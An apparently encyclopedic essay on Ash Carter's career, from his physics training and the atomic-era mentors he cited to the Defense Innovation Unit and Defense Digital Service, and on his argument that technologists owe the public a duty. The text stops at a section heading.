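# Ash Carter on technologists' duty to the public, and its roots in his Pentagon work

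## Who was Ash Carter, and what did he learn from the atomic physicists?

Ashton Baldwin "Ash" Carter (24 September 1954 – 24 October 2022) was an American physicist who served as the twenty-fifth US Secretary of Defense from 2015 to 2017, under President Barack Obama. He then returned to Harvard University, where he spent his last years arguing that technologists, people whose technical training lets them build or judge a technology, have a duty to the public to help steer it. He traced this belief to physicists of the generation that built the first nuclear weapons, several of whom he had known as a young man. He said they were proud of the bomb and also spent decades working on the dangers that came with it.

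### From quarks to missiles

Carter took an unusual route into defense. At Yale he earned honors in physics and medieval history, writing one thesis on the charmed quark and another on the Latin of monks in twelfth-century Flanders. A Rhodes scholarship then took him to Oxford, where, according to Rhodes House's *Ashton Carter*, he earned his doctorate in physics in 1979. He studied quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds quarks together, and expected to stay in physics for life.

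In a short autobiography of 2006, Harvard Kennedy School Magazine's *Faculty Career Profile*, Carter recalled that several senior physicists urged him to take a year's leave and join a study at the Office of Technology Assessment, a small agency that advised Congress on scientific questions. The study examined how to base the MX, a new ten-warhead intercontinental missile, so that a Soviet first strike could not destroy it. President Jimmy Carter's administration wanted to hide 200 of the missiles among 4,600 shelters in the southwestern desert. The team looked at every alternative it could think of, and Ash Carter worked through a proposal to hang the 200,000-pound missile under airships that would circle over the United States without landing. He came away thinking that the analysis behind important public policies was "superficial and even dishonest", and decided to change careers.

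The posts that followed, with dates from the curriculum vitae that Harvard Kennedy School (2018) published, were these:

| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 1980–1981 | Office of Technology Assessment, US Congress |
| 1981–1982 | Program Analysis and Evaluation, Office of the Secretary of Defense |
| 1982–1984 | Research fellow, Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) |
| 1984–1993 | Harvard faculty; from 1990, director of its Center for Science and International Affairs |
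| 1993–1996 | Assistant Secretary of Defense for International Security Policy |
| 1997–2009 | Co-director, Preventive Defense Project, Harvard and Stanford |
| 2009–2011 | Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition, Technology, and Logistics |
| 2011–2013 | Deputy Secretary of Defense |
| 2015–2017 | Secretary of Defense |
| From 2017 | Director, Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs, Harvard |

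Carter's first Pentagon job was a junior one covering nuclear forces, missile defenses and space systems, and he felt stifled in it. Later, as Under Secretary, he was the department's chief weapons buyer. Rosenberg writes in *Ashton Carter Returns to Kennedy School* that as Deputy Secretary he oversaw the department's management, personnel, strategy and budget. He was still directing the Belfer Center when he died of a heart attack in Boston at 68.

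### What he said the physicists taught him

In an August 2018 lecture to the Aspen Strategy Group, a foreign policy forum, Carter named his mentors as Hans Bethe, Edward Teller, Sidney Drell and Richard Garwin. The Belfer Center published the lecture as *Shaping Disruptive Technological Change for Public Good*. Bethe had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, where the Manhattan Project designed the atomic bomb during World War II. Teller had also worked there before becoming the leading advocate of the hydrogen bomb. Drell and Garwin were younger and began working on weapons questions after the war.

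In *What I Learned from the People who Built the Atom Bomb*, Carter (2017) described the older physicists as proud of their work. They believed that their weapon had ended one world war and deterred another, and they were glad to have made nuclear power possible. But because they understood the technology, they also understood its risks better than most people did, and they saw it as their job to work on those risks as technical problems. They helped to develop reconnaissance satellites, because an arms control agreement does little good if neither side can check it. They also worked on containment vessels to hold in radioactive material if a reactor leaked. In the 2018 lecture Carter added civil defense, missile defense and nonproliferation. The physicists' example convinced him for the rest of his life that nobody can stop the advance of knowledge, but people can steer it, and those who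 understand it best have to help.

This story comes mostly from Carter himself, and his 2006 autobiography appeared some 27 years after the invitation it describes. But he wrote it about a decade before his time as Secretary and his public campaign, and he already said then that the senior figures in his field thought their successors "had a responsibility to remain involved in these matters". He therefore did not make up the origin to suit the later argument. He also admitted to less lofty motives. He had shown little interest in public affairs before, the MX was a hot issue, and he "flattered" himself that a physicist with a history degree had something unusual to offer.

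Of the four mentors, Drell has the clearest part in Carter's story. In an April 2015 speech at Stanford, quoted in *Secretary Carter praises mentors Sid Drell and Bill Perry* from the Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), which Drell co-founded, Carter recalled that Drell had examined his Oxford thesis and later recommended him for the MX team. As a young researcher, Carter used to hang around the Drells' house at dinnertime, hoping to be invited in. There is also some evidence from the period for Bethe and Garwin, whom Carter thanked along with Drell in a 1984 paper on missile defense. He did not thank Teller, which is unsurprising because Teller was among the best-known champions of the program the paper criticized, while Bethe and Garwin were among its best-known opponents. The four did not teach him a common position on weapons, but if they taught him one thing, it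 was that physicists should take part in the debate over them.

### Judging "Star Wars"

Carter joined that argument with his 1984 paper. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan had called on scientists to find a way to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". Much of the excitement was about weapons in space, chiefly lasers and particle beams, that would destroy Soviet missiles in their boost phase, the few minutes after launch when the rocket engines are still burning. A missile is most exposed then because it is hot, easy to see, and still carrying all its warheads.

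Carter's *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (1984) examined how an attacker could counter such a defense. A missile like the MX burns out after about three minutes, at an altitude of around 200 kilometers. Studies for the Defense Department had shown that a missile of about the same size could burn out in under a minute, at 80 to 90 kilometers, if it carried 25 percent less payload. That would leave the defense a third of the time, and the missile would finish burning inside the atmosphere, where some kinds of beam cannot reach. The Soviet Union could also attack the defending satellites, build more missiles, or turn to bombers and cruise missiles, which the system would not stop. Because cities are so fragile, a defense would have to be nearly perfect to protect the population.

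Carter judged the prospect of such a defense "so remote that it should not serve as the basis of public expectation". He was much more careful about less ambitious defenses, calling their wisdom "controversial". He set out their supporters' goals and the critics' replies, and allowed that older kinds of interceptor might be enough for modest purposes.

Carter summarized his findings more bluntly in the 2017 essay, writing that he had evaluated Reagan's idea "for the Pentagon" and concluded that it wouldn't work. That conclusion is fair as a verdict on a shield over the whole country, though it omits the distinction he had drawn in 1984. He was wrong about the Pentagon, however. He wrote the paper under contract to the Office of Technology Assessment, which served Congress, as he correctly stated in his 2006 account.

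The slip matters because the Pentagon opposed Carter's paper. Warner (1984), in *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment*, a critique for the conservative Heritage Foundation, reported that the Defense Department formally asked the agency to withdraw the paper, citing "numerous errors" and "false conclusions". Warner also charged that the paper had disclosed sensitive material, and reported that other critics complained the agency should never have hired an author with Carter's views. Warner was a hostile source, but the dispute was real. In 1988 the American Physical Society gave Carter an award for explaining the physics of the arms race, which lends some support to his claim that most of the scientific community took his side.

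He learned from the episode that a physicist could tell the public something its leaders had missed or did not want to hear. He seems to have held that view at the time. According to the archive's summary of GBH's *Interview with Ashton Carter, 1987* (1987), a conversation for a television history of the nuclear age, he compared Reagan and his Secretary of Defense, Caspar Weinberger, to ordinary citizens, and described Jimmy Carter and Harold Brown as experts who had gone into the science in far more detail. His analysis may not have changed the outcome, since Reagan kept the program going. In 2017 Ash Carter wrote that "better paths were taken" because of his technical knowledge, and this episode was the weaker of his two examples.

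### Securing the Soviet arsenal

The stronger example came in 1991, as the Soviet Union fell apart with its nuclear weapons spread over several republics. That November, a Harvard team published *Soviet Nuclear Fission* (Carter, Miller and colleagues, 1991), a study of who would control the weapons. This example has a witness other than Carter, Senator Sam Nunn. He later told a White House forum that he and Representative Les Aspin had already tried that autumn to get Congress to fund help for the Soviets in controlling their weapons, but had dropped the idea in the face of heavy opposition. Then Carter presented the study to Nunn and Senator Richard Lugar, who brought in other senators. Nunn said it had "an astounding effect". Within three or four weeks there was a consensus, and Congress passed what became the Nunn-Lugar program, with $400 million in its first year.

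In March 1992 Carter and his Harvard colleague Graham Allison complained in The Washington Post that the government was spending the money too timidly (Belfer Center, 1992). About 3,000 long-range warheads were still in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, and they wanted all of them in Russia by the end of the year. Many of their proposals were simple, such as bulletproof blankets for warheads in transit and secure containers for storage. They also wrote that the future of these weapons was "too important to be left to the bomb builders", which is hard to square with Carter's later praise of the atomic scientists. They meant Russia's atomic ministry, which they accused of trying to sell its services abroad, and Carter evidently did not think that building a weapon made anyone a good guardian of it.

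From 1993 he ran the program as Assistant Secretary. Declassified records in the National Security Archive's *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991* (2016) put the number of strategic warheads outside Russia at 3,429. Dick Cheney, then Secretary of Defense, had warned in December 1991 that even a 99 percent success rate could leave 250 Soviet weapons unaccounted for. None leaked, and the archive gives Nunn-Lugar much of the credit.

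Carter's share of that credit is harder to settle. The same records include a CIA judgment from September 1991 that Soviet controls were generally adequate, barring a major crisis such as civil war, and a Russian assessment that Ukraine could not have kept its aging warheads safely for long. Nunn had worried about loose weapons since visiting American nuclear sites in Germany in 1975. But his testimony does show that a technical study turned a failed proposal into law within weeks, which is very close to what Carter later said technologists could do.

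### Ten weeks instead of ten years

The third episode had less to do with physics. In 2010, during the American troop surge in Afghanistan, Carter was Under Secretary and managed large, slow programs, including the F-35 fighter and a new refueling tanker. But he said in the 2018 lecture that his daily preoccupation was getting the troops what they needed to win and to protect themselves. This included surveillance balloons, ways to counter roadside bombs, dogs, ballistic underwear, and new armored vehicles that could survive a mine blast. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Ashton Baldwin Carter* credits him with leading the production of thousands of these vehicles.

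The Pentagon normally planned its purchases over ten years. Carter found that a war required programs that took ten weeks, or even ten days, and he began to ask why the department should wait for a war to move that fast. An enemy might strike with little warning, and he did not want to look back on things the Pentagon could have done but hadn't because it was still on "the old Cold War tempo". This episode persuaded him that government had to buy and build faster, in addition to needing technical people, as the first two had taught him.

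### Public purpose, and why not "public policy"

By the time he left office, Carter called the goal of all this work "public purpose," meaning the public good that technologists and government pursue together. He preferred the term to "public policy" because that phrase suggests something governments do, and he thought governments could no longer do it alone.

His reason was a change he had seen during his career. In the Belfer Center lecture, he said that when he started out, most important technology came from America, and most of that came from government or work close to it. By 2018 neither was true, and technology had become commercial and global. He met an early example of this change in his first Pentagon job. In 1981, one of his office's duties was to lead Weinberger's fight against the breakup of AT&T, the telephone monopoly the military relied on. The fight was hopeless, and Carter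 later compared his office to the last Japanese soldier on Saipan, still charging about the jungle after the emperor had surrendered. Instead of keeping the monopoly, the Pentagon got an advisory council meant to ensure that the deregulated network kept serving the public interest.

This concern is well documented, unlike the story about his mentors. In 1992 Carter co-wrote *Beyond Spinoff*, a book on military and commercial technologies whose title refers to the old assumption that civilian products emerge as by-products of defense research. That assumption still had some truth in 2018. Carter often pointed out that lidar, the laser sensing used in driverless cars, was a military invention from an MIT laboratory. The government also still funded research. By his figure in 2017, the Pentagon spent $72 billion a year on research and development, more than twice as much as Google, Apple and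 Microsoft combined. But the government was no longer the main source of the technologies that mattered, and it had lost much of its influence over how they developed.

Physicists of Bethe's generation who wanted to influence decisions about the bomb had to persuade one government, which owned the laboratories and the weapons. Carter concluded that some of the moral guidance would now have to come from entrepreneurs and companies. Many of the young technologists he met who wanted to do something useful did not want a career in government. As Secretary, he had tried to bring such people into defense work through an office in Silicon Valley and short tours of duty at the Pentagon.

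## What did Carter build at the Pentagon, and did it work?

Carter announced both the office and the tours of duty in April 2015 in "Rewiring the Pentagon", his talk for Stanford's annual Drell Lecture, which honors his mentor Sidney Drell. According to the Department of Defense's *Carter Seeks Tech-sector Partnerships for Innovation*, he reminded the audience how much the military and Silicon Valley had built together. GPS began as a defense project, and Apple's voice assistant, Siri, grew partly out of Pentagon-funded research. But the same technologies were now on sale to anyone, including people who would use them against American forces. He proposed partnership in response and spoke of a chance to "renew trust".

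The steps he announced were small. The Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, or DIUx, would be an office in Silicon Valley where military people and local reservists would scout for new technology and get to know the companies making it. A Pentagon branch of the US Digital Service, which grew out of the team that helped rescue the government's health insurance website, would work on software and data problems. The Pentagon would also put a little money into a pilot with In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that backs startups for the intelligence agencies. And it would try to get more out of a program that sent about 15 of its people a year to companies such as Oracle and FedEx, because after they returned, it made poor use of what they had learned.

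Carter said he wanted technologists to contribute "even if only for a time or a project". That was a much smaller commitment than the decades Bethe and Drell had spent advising the government, and a software engineer with a good job might agree to it.

### A second start for DIUx

DIUx lasted about a year in its first form. In *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, described this phase as building connections with industry. But a startup interested in working with the military still had to get through its buying process, and Carter admitted that the first year had exposed shortcomings in the tools DIUx was using.

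Carter relaunched DIUx in May 2016 with its own contracting staff, a $30 million funding request to Congress, a second office in Boston, and a direct line to him. He wanted the direct line to show that the unit mattered to him and to allow quick decisions. "I can't afford to have everybody do that," he said in Air Force Reserve Command's *Carter Announces Version 2.0 of Defense Innovation Unit Experimental* (2016).

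The new head, Raj Shah, was a technology entrepreneur who also flew F-16s for the Air National Guard. He had flown at night near the Iraq-Iran border, often at 500 miles an hour, in a jet that had GPS but no moving map showing the border. Private pilots in Cessnas had such a map on their iPads. Shah said adding it to the F-16 would have cost many millions of dollars and taken years.

Some people thought DIUx was too small. In *Remarks by Secretary Carter at the Defense One Tech Summit*, from June 2016, the moderator pointed out that $30 million was not much by Pentagon standards and asked why the unit did not have a three-star general and a staff of 500. Carter replied that the money was beside the point, because DIUx was meant to be a funnel into the Pentagon's whole research budget of about $72 billion. He compared its job to an "impedance match", an engineering term for adjusting two circuits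 so that power passes easily from one to the other.

### From a posted problem to production

The relaunched unit's main invention was a purchasing method called the commercial solutions opening. DIUx developed it with Army contracting experts at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey, using wider powers Congress had recently granted to pay for prototypes. Carter explained the steps in a July 2016 speech in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which the Department of Defense published as *Remarks On Opening DIUx East and Announcing the Defense Innovation Board*.

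First, DIUx posts a problem on its website, such as how to find unknown weaknesses in a network. It describes the problem broadly and leaves the solution open, whereas a normal defense purchase starts from a long list of requirements. Any company can answer, and GAO reports that the answer is usually no more than five pages or 15 slides. DIUx then invites the most promising companies to pitch, and they can use the same slides they show investors. It negotiates an award with the winner, including who will own the intellectual property. Carter aimed to issue the money within 60 days of the first meeting.

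The award is an "other transaction agreement," a type of contract largely exempt from the usual federal procurement rules. If the prototype works and companies competed for the original award, the military can sign a production deal without holding another competition. DIUx also tried to find a customer inside the military who would share the cost from the start, so that somebody would want the product once the prototype was finished.

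The first award, to Halo Neuroscience, took 31 days, which is very fast for the Pentagon. The company made a device that looked like a pair of headphones and stimulated the brain with a weak electric current, which was supposed to help the wearer get more out of training. The purpose of the award was to have special operations teams test whether the device improved their marksmanship, close combat skills and strength training. The award was a success as a test of the buying process, but the military did not yet know whether the device worked.

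### Tours of duty and friendly hackers

DIUx mostly dealt with companies, while the Defense Digital Service, the Pentagon's branch of the US Digital Service, recruited individuals. Its director, Chris Lynch, hired coders from companies such as Google, Palantir and Shopify for a year or two in government, or for a single project, which Carter called a "tour of duty". They helped the Pentagon share records with the Department of Veterans Affairs so that veterans could get their benefits. Other teams worked on the next generation of GPS, on the systems for tracking sexual assaults, and on travel bookings for nearly three million military and civilian employees.

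Their best-known project was Hack the Pentagon. Many technology companies offer bug bounties, which pay outsiders who find and report security flaws, but no federal agency had tried this. The Pentagon invited hackers to register, vetted them, and let them look for flaws in its systems. They had found 80 by the middle of May 2016, according to Air Force Reserve Command. A month later, with the pilot nearly over, Carter said that more than 1,400 hackers had registered and that they had found more than 100 flaws. He credited Lynch with the idea and said there was "not really a good answer" when he asked why the government had never done this. By July he was extending the program to other parts of the Pentagon.

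The bug bounty is a good example of what Carter hoped technologists would bring to the Pentagon. Such programs were already common in the tech industry, but it took someone from the industry to suggest one.

### A board of outsiders

Carter set up the Defense Innovation Board in 2016 to collect more ideas of that kind. Eric Schmidt of Alphabet, Google's parent company, chaired it. The members Carter named included Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, and Jennifer Pahlka, the founder of Code for America. "I'm not expecting them to know about defense," he said at the June conference. The Pentagon had plenty of people who did, and he wanted to hear what had worked elsewhere.

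The board had some influence. According to Defense One's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026), the Pentagon adopted the board's recommendations on large-scale cloud computing and on ethical principles for artificial intelligence. The cloud recommendation also raised a possible conflict of interest, because Google and Amazon both sold cloud computing. The advice may have been sound, but a department that asks company leaders what to buy needs firm rules about when they must step aside.

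### Did the technology reach the troops?

In the July 2016 speech, Carter said people should judge DIUx above all by how much new technology it got to troops. His other measures were its ties with technology leaders, how many other Pentagon offices copied its methods, and whether it would eventually "put itself out of business" because the whole department was working the same way.

GAO found that DIU made 450 prototype awards, worth about $1.7 billion, in fiscal years 2016 to 2023, and that 62 of them led to production. It also reported a success rate of 51 percent. That rate is much higher than 62 out of 450 because it counts projects, which can include several awards, and excludes projects that had not yet completed a prototype. It does not mean that half of everything the unit paid for reached soldiers. Still, about half is a respectable rate for experiments, and DIU officials defended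 it as a reasonable level of risk.

The auditors looked more closely at six of the larger projects. They chose them for variety, so the results say little about the average.

| Project | Spending through fiscal 2023 | Outcome by late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting GPS disruption from commercial data | $8.3 million | Three of four prototypes supplying data to users |
| Linking government and commercial satellite networks | $26.0 million | Nine prototypes due to finish by September 2024 |
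| Small underwater drone for the Navy | $16.9 million | Prototypes finished in 2019; one production contract in 2023 |
| Commercial data on cyber threats | $3.4 million | Three of four prototypes in production |
| Software for targeting from open-source data | $51.3 million | Production agreement awarded |
| Design for a more fuel-efficient aircraft | $52.2 million | One design went on to further prototyping |

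Two prototypes of the underwater drone were ready in 2019, but the Navy didn't sign a production contract for one of them until 2023. DIUx could speed up the start of a project, but it depended on the rest of the Pentagon to finish it. Officials told GAO that a working prototype could still be abandoned because nobody found long-term funding for it.

Even making awards took longer than Carter had hoped. By the time of the audit, the unit aimed to make an award within 60 to 90 days of receiving a company's proposal. It took about 172 days on average and missed the 90-day limit on 85 percent of its awards. Officials kept the goal but called it an ideal. The unit had set a numerical target only in some years for moving technology to troops, Carter's most important measure.

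In August 2023 the unit itself, which had by then dropped "Experimental" from its name and become DIU, said its work so far had had a limited effect. This was partly because the Pentagon struggled to buy new technology in large quantities and DIU was in a poor position to fix that. DIU promised to concentrate on the military's most urgent needs. Congress responded by raising the budget for DIU and its components to about $983 million in fiscal year 2024, more than five times the year before and about $589 million more than the Pentagon had requested. As of September 2024, DIU had still not set measurable goals for the new approach.

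Carter's answer to the skeptics holds up better. More than 90 percent of the money for DIU's prototypes came from its partners, mainly the armed services. The unit did channel money from other parts of the military, which were willing to spend their own budgets through it.

### Widely copied, and still in business

Carter's methods appear to have spread widely. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) reports that Pentagon spending through such agreements, for prototypes and production, rose from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to over $18 billion in 2024. In 2025 the Secretary of Defense made them the default for certain software purchases, and the President ordered the Pentagon to prefer them more generally. The armed services also set up their own innovation offices.

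DIUx deserves only part of the credit for this, because Congress first allowed such agreements in 1989 and the total for 2021 included $3.4 billion for the COVID-19 response. Ten recipients accounted for 57 percent of the spending between 2021 and 2024, whereas Carter had imagined that the money might go mainly to two people in a garage. Four of the ten were organizations that manage groups of companies and pass most of the money on to them, and another four were the established contractors Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, L3Harris and Raytheon. The Pentagon does not have full figures on how much of the money reaches newcomers, and it cannot say how many of its prototypes led to production.

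Fast contracts can also go wrong. The Army awarded Microsoft a production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion for augmented-reality headsets, then cut the program back after hardware and software problems. GAO quotes no one blaming the type of contract, and officials told it that a well-written agreement cannot make up for a poorly planned purchase.

DIU has not put itself out of business. In January 2025 the Defense Innovation Board, which Carter had created alongside it, called for DIU to have a bigger budget and more infrastructure (Albon, 2025, *Trump's Pentagon should expand innovation hub, tech panel says*). A year later the Pentagon made the unit a permanent part of the department. Government offices seldom close because they have succeeded, so Carter's last measure was always optimistic. But DIU's own account of its limited effect suggests a better reason for its survival. Other offices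 had copied its quick contracts, but the Pentagon was still slow to buy the finished products in quantity.

### What the counts leave out

All of these figures describe purchases. A production award shows that some part of the military wanted a product enough to pay for it. It does not show that the product made the public safer, that the people who built it had any say in how the military would use it, or that they warned the government about risks, as Carter's mentors had.

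The figures also don't show why companies took part. At the June 2016 conference, the moderator asked whether technology companies were coming forward out of patriotism or because it was good for business. Carter answered that these were people who wanted to make a difference and were inspired by the mission. He was probably right about some of them, but the data would include companies that won contracts whatever their motives. The audits also did not measure how many technologists served, how long they stayed, or what they did afterward.

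The Defense Digital Service is better evidence for Carter's idea of public service, though there is much less data on it. Its recruits left private companies for a while to work on projects like veterans' records, where the benefit to the public is easy to see.

### What is left in late 2026

The Defense Digital Service has all but disappeared. The Pentagon had already folded it into a larger body, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which was fully running by 2022, according to the trade news site DefenseScoop. In April 2025 its 14 remaining staff were all leaving. The director, Jennifer Hay, planned to go by May, 11 others were taking the Trump administration's offer of deferred resignation, and two more were leaving too, according to WLS-AM's *Pentagon's Defense Digital Service team resigns en masse* (2025), which summarized Politico's reporting. They had clashed with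 the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team then under Elon Musk. The Daily Beast's *Elite Pentagon Unit Resigns En Masse After Clashing With DOGE* quotes Hay as saying "either we die quickly or we die slowly". A Pentagon spokesman said the larger office would absorb the team's functions. That may preserve the projects, but the outsiders Carter had wanted to bring into the Pentagon had left.

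DIU is bigger and more secure than it was under Carter, but its work is narrower. Its director, Doug Beck, resigned in August 2025. *Defense Innovation Unit head Doug Beck resigns* (Albon, 2025) described the circumstances as unclear. In January 2026 the Pentagon named Owen West, a former assistant secretary, to succeed him. The Defense Innovation Unit (2026) said at the time that its core mission was still to speed up the military's use of commercial technology. But in May, West (2026) told Congress that the core mission was to deliver "high-tech lethality our military wants". In an interview that summer, reported in DefenseScoop's *DIU aims to reduce the military's 'cost per kill'* (2026), he explained how he would reorganize the unit.

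West cut DIU's seven areas of work (artificial intelligence, autonomy, cyber, energy, human systems, space and emerging technologies) to three. Bennet (2026), in *New DIU Director Owen West Leading Agency's Tech Priority Realignment*, lists the new areas as unmanned systems, "kill webs", which involve networks and sensors, and "10x" technologies. According to DefenseScoop, West's first memo to staff allowed other programs only if they saved enough money to pay for more weapons and training. Carter's stated purpose for DIUx was also to strengthen the military, but in 2016 he talked about injured troops recovering faster and new ways to fight infectious disease. Such projects would be harder to justify under West's rules.

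West took a leave of absence in October 2026 to run the Pentagon's drone programs, and his deputy, the former venture capital investor Travis Metz, became acting director. Vincent (2026), in *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes 'leave of absence'*, reports that Metz answers directly to the Secretary. Carter had insisted on this direct reporting line in 2016, the Pentagon dropped it in 2018, and Congress restored it by law in 2023. But the department's chief technology officer, Michael (2026), told Congress in May that the Secretary had placed DIU under Michael's leadership, so the reporting line is less simple than it looks.

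In January 2026 the War Department (2026), as the administration now calls the Pentagon, announced that the Defense Innovation Board would merge with the much older Defense Science Board to form a Science, Technology and Innovation Board. The new board has experts from private companies as well as defense scientists. Defense One noted that the Pentagon's latest AI strategy does not mention the ethical principles that the Defense Innovation Board had proposed, and asked whether the new board would hold public meetings, as that board had. The Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026) scheduled a three-day meeting in Huntsville, Alabama, in May 2026 to consider the status of a missile test site on a Pacific atoll. The meeting was to be closed to the public because the material was classified.

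## Why did Carter think technologists owe the public a duty, and does the argument hold?

As Secretary, Carter invited technologists to help, and after he left the Pentagon in January 2017, he began telling them they were obliged to. He made the case in an essay for MIT Technology Review in November 2017, in the Aspen lecture of August 2018, and in a shorter version of the lecture that The Atlantic published that November. He never set out the argument formally, but it can be pieced together from the three texts and tested.

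### The argument and the reasons behind it

Carter started from the lesson he had drawn from the physicists, that people can steer technical progress but not stop it. In the lecture, which the Belfer Center published, he said it was true "only directionally" that technology unfolds by its own logic. Which technologies develop fastest depends on what inventors are trying to do and what they get paid for, such as improving health, selling advertising or defending a country.

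Markets therefore already steer technology, but Carter did not trust them to steer it toward the public good. In the Atlantic essay, reprinted as the Belfer Center's *America Needs to Align Technology with a Public Purpose*, he wrote that "we ourselves—not only market forces" should do that. Government has to set some of the rules, but legislators and judges seldom understand the technology well enough to write good ones alone, so the people who do understand it must help.

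The public's need for help does not by itself show that any particular person has a duty to provide it. Carter's moral reason, which he credited to the atomic physicists, was that great ability to make change brings great responsibility. In the 2017 essay, he described two kinds of responsibility. One comes with "creating changes of great consequence" and applies to people who built something. The other is an obligation to use technical knowledge "in the service of civic life", and it applies to anyone who has that knowledge. Hans Bethe had both, since he had worked on the bomb. Carter had only the second when he joined the MX missile study. It is easier to see why Facebook's founder owes the public something for Facebook than why an engineer elsewhere does.

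Carter also appealed to technologists' self-interest. In 2017 he warned that if they did not deal with the problems of social media, lawyers, legislators and regulators would "solve" them instead (his quotation marks). By 2020 he was also worried about technology's reputation. In the Harvard Gazette's *Bending technology toward the light*, he said that if innovation did not do more good than harm, people would see the motives behind technology as "amoral at best and immoral at worst".

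A company acting out of self-interest may do less than duty requires, because it can stop once it has done enough to keep regulators away. When Mark Zuckerberg testified to Congress in April 2018, he gave an account of Facebook's ethics that, Carter complained, "sufficed for one news cycle". That account succeeded as a way of avoiding regulation, so only the moral reason explains why Carter was so disappointed.

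### An invitation before it was an obligation

Carter had made a different appeal while in office. In *Remarks by Secretary Carter at the "Wait What?" three-day Future Technology Forum*, he told researchers in St. Louis in September 2015 that Russia and China were trying to close the gap with the American military. He promised "tons of interesting challenges" and called defending one's country one of the noblest things a person can do. When he opened DIUx's Boston office in July 2016, he said the Pentagon had some of the most "exciting and consequential problems" in technology, according to the Department of Defense. That September he put the burden on the military, saying "We have to adapt" if the Pentagon was going to draw young people in, according to Air University.

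People usually call an act noble when nobody could have demanded it, but by November 2017 Carter was demanding that technologists serve the public. His account of his own career had also changed. In St. Louis he said he had gone into defense work "on a lark" after hearing William Perry, then a senior Pentagon official, speak at a physics conference. He did not mention the builders of the atomic bomb, who became central to his account two years later.

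Carter already had this sense of duty by 2006, as his autobiography shows. But in 2015 and 2016 he was recruiting, and few people take a job because someone tells them they have a duty to. As Secretary he wanted help for the military. At Harvard he extended the duty to social media, biotechnology and jobs, where he had no tours of duty to offer.

### From farm to factory

Carter's main evidence that markets alone do not protect the public was the move from farms to factories. Hundreds of millions of people changed their way of life, and most were much better off in the end. But the change took decades, during which there were urban slums, the rise of communism, and outright failure in some countries, notably Russia. Carter said the eventual success was "far from the work of the invisible hand".

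In the United States, Carter gave much of the credit to the reformers of the Progressive Era, around the turn of the twentieth century. They brought in food and drug regulation, child labor laws and public health boards. Such rules gave people a reason to trust food and other products once they no longer knew who made them, which helped make mass markets possible. Carter wanted a similar effort for digital technology, but he doubted that society would have decades to work it out this time.

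Some of Carter's history is imprecise. He credited Britain's Chartists with helping to introduce regulation of food and medicines, but they campaigned mainly for the vote. He also listed labor unions and compulsory schooling among the Progressives' creations, but both began earlier. These mistakes only slightly weaken his point about markets.

A bigger difficulty is that the reforms came mostly from journalists, unions, lawyers and legislators. The reforms are good evidence for regulation but weak evidence that technologists have a special duty. Carter had himself warned technologists in 2017 about leaving things to lawyers and legislators. He could have cited Harvey Wiley, the chief chemist at the Department of Agriculture, who tested the safety of preservatives by feeding them to volunteers and campaigned for the 1906 law that first regulated food and drugs nationally. Carter wanted engineers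 to do roughly the same for social media, but he does not mention Wiley in the lecture or the Atlantic essay.

### What Carter would have done about Facebook

Carter examined social media more fully than any other problem. He cited a Pew survey in which 91 percent of Americans felt they had lost control of their personal data. To Carter, everyone at the 2018 hearings seemed to agree on a mix of self-regulation by companies and informed regulation by government, but nothing came of the hearings. He blamed both Zuckerberg and the members of Congress, who he said were badly prepared, and he wished they had been as unprepared when they questioned him about war and peace.

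In Carter's view, Facebook chose posts mainly to maximize advertising revenue, and showed people more of what they had looked at before for the same reason. In the lecture he imagined feeds that would instead put the user's own choices first, show whatever was popular with everyone else, or carry material selected by professional journalists. A company could also share its profits with the people whose data it used. Carter wanted several of these models available at once, like television channels, so that people could switch between them, compare and pay accordingly. A public commission would write some rules for all of them, beyond the usual bans on terrorism and child pornography.

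Carter was wary of simply breaking Facebook up, because the pieces might compete for the lowest common denominator. But he rejected the view that antitrust law cannot apply to a free service. He quoted Justice William Douglas, who thought the law existed to keep private companies from holding power that only a democratic government should have. Carter presented this as the early understanding of the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890. The quotation comes from a dissent Douglas wrote in 1948, so it does not settle what the law allows.

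The feed proposal is a good example of what a technologist can add. A technologist knows that engineers choose what a feed maximizes and could choose something else, which is easy to miss in a debate about which posts to delete. The commission proposal is weaker. Carter's precedent was *I Love Lucy*, the 1950s comedy in which a married couple slept in twin beds for decency. But broadcasters largely set those standards themselves, and a government body making rules about lawful posts would face First Amendment limits, which Carter did not discuss.

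Carter thought the hearings would have gone better if Congress had still had the Office of Technology Assessment, his first employer in Washington. Congress had closed it in 1995, when Newt Gingrich's Republicans were shrinking the government. In Carter's account, the office would have consulted Facebook, its competitors, technical experts, lawyers and lobbyists, and then given members options. He also remembered a group of senators in the 1980s who followed arms control talks with advice from a panel of scientists. Providing Congress with expert advice was the most practical of his ideas, since it lets technologists contribute without handing them the decision. It would not have ended the arguments, though, as the dispute over Carter's missile defense paper for the same office had shown.

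In biotechnology, Carter expected trouble because the work was becoming easy enough for amateurs. Anyone could send off a DNA sample and get the sequence back overnight, and startups in Cambridge could use shared equipment that had cost millions of dollars. He worried about designer pathogens and wealthy parents buying genetic advantages for their children. Research money from the National Institutes of Health comes with rules on human subjects and personal information, which venture capital may not. Scientists had followed those rules partly because their funding depended on it, so their own sense of duty would matter more once the money came from elsewhere.

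Carter had less to offer on jobs. He told engineers working on the driverless car to save some energy for the "carless driver", and suggested that technology could create new kinds of work and spread training online. He put the number of drivers at risk at "millions" in 2017 and "tens of thousands" in 2018. His argument from special knowledge is weakest here, because knowing how to build a self-driving truck does little to help decide who should pay to retrain the drivers it replaces.

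### The physicists he left out

Carter's argument seems to have attracted little published criticism, so the objections below come from comparing his texts with one another and with the history they rely on.

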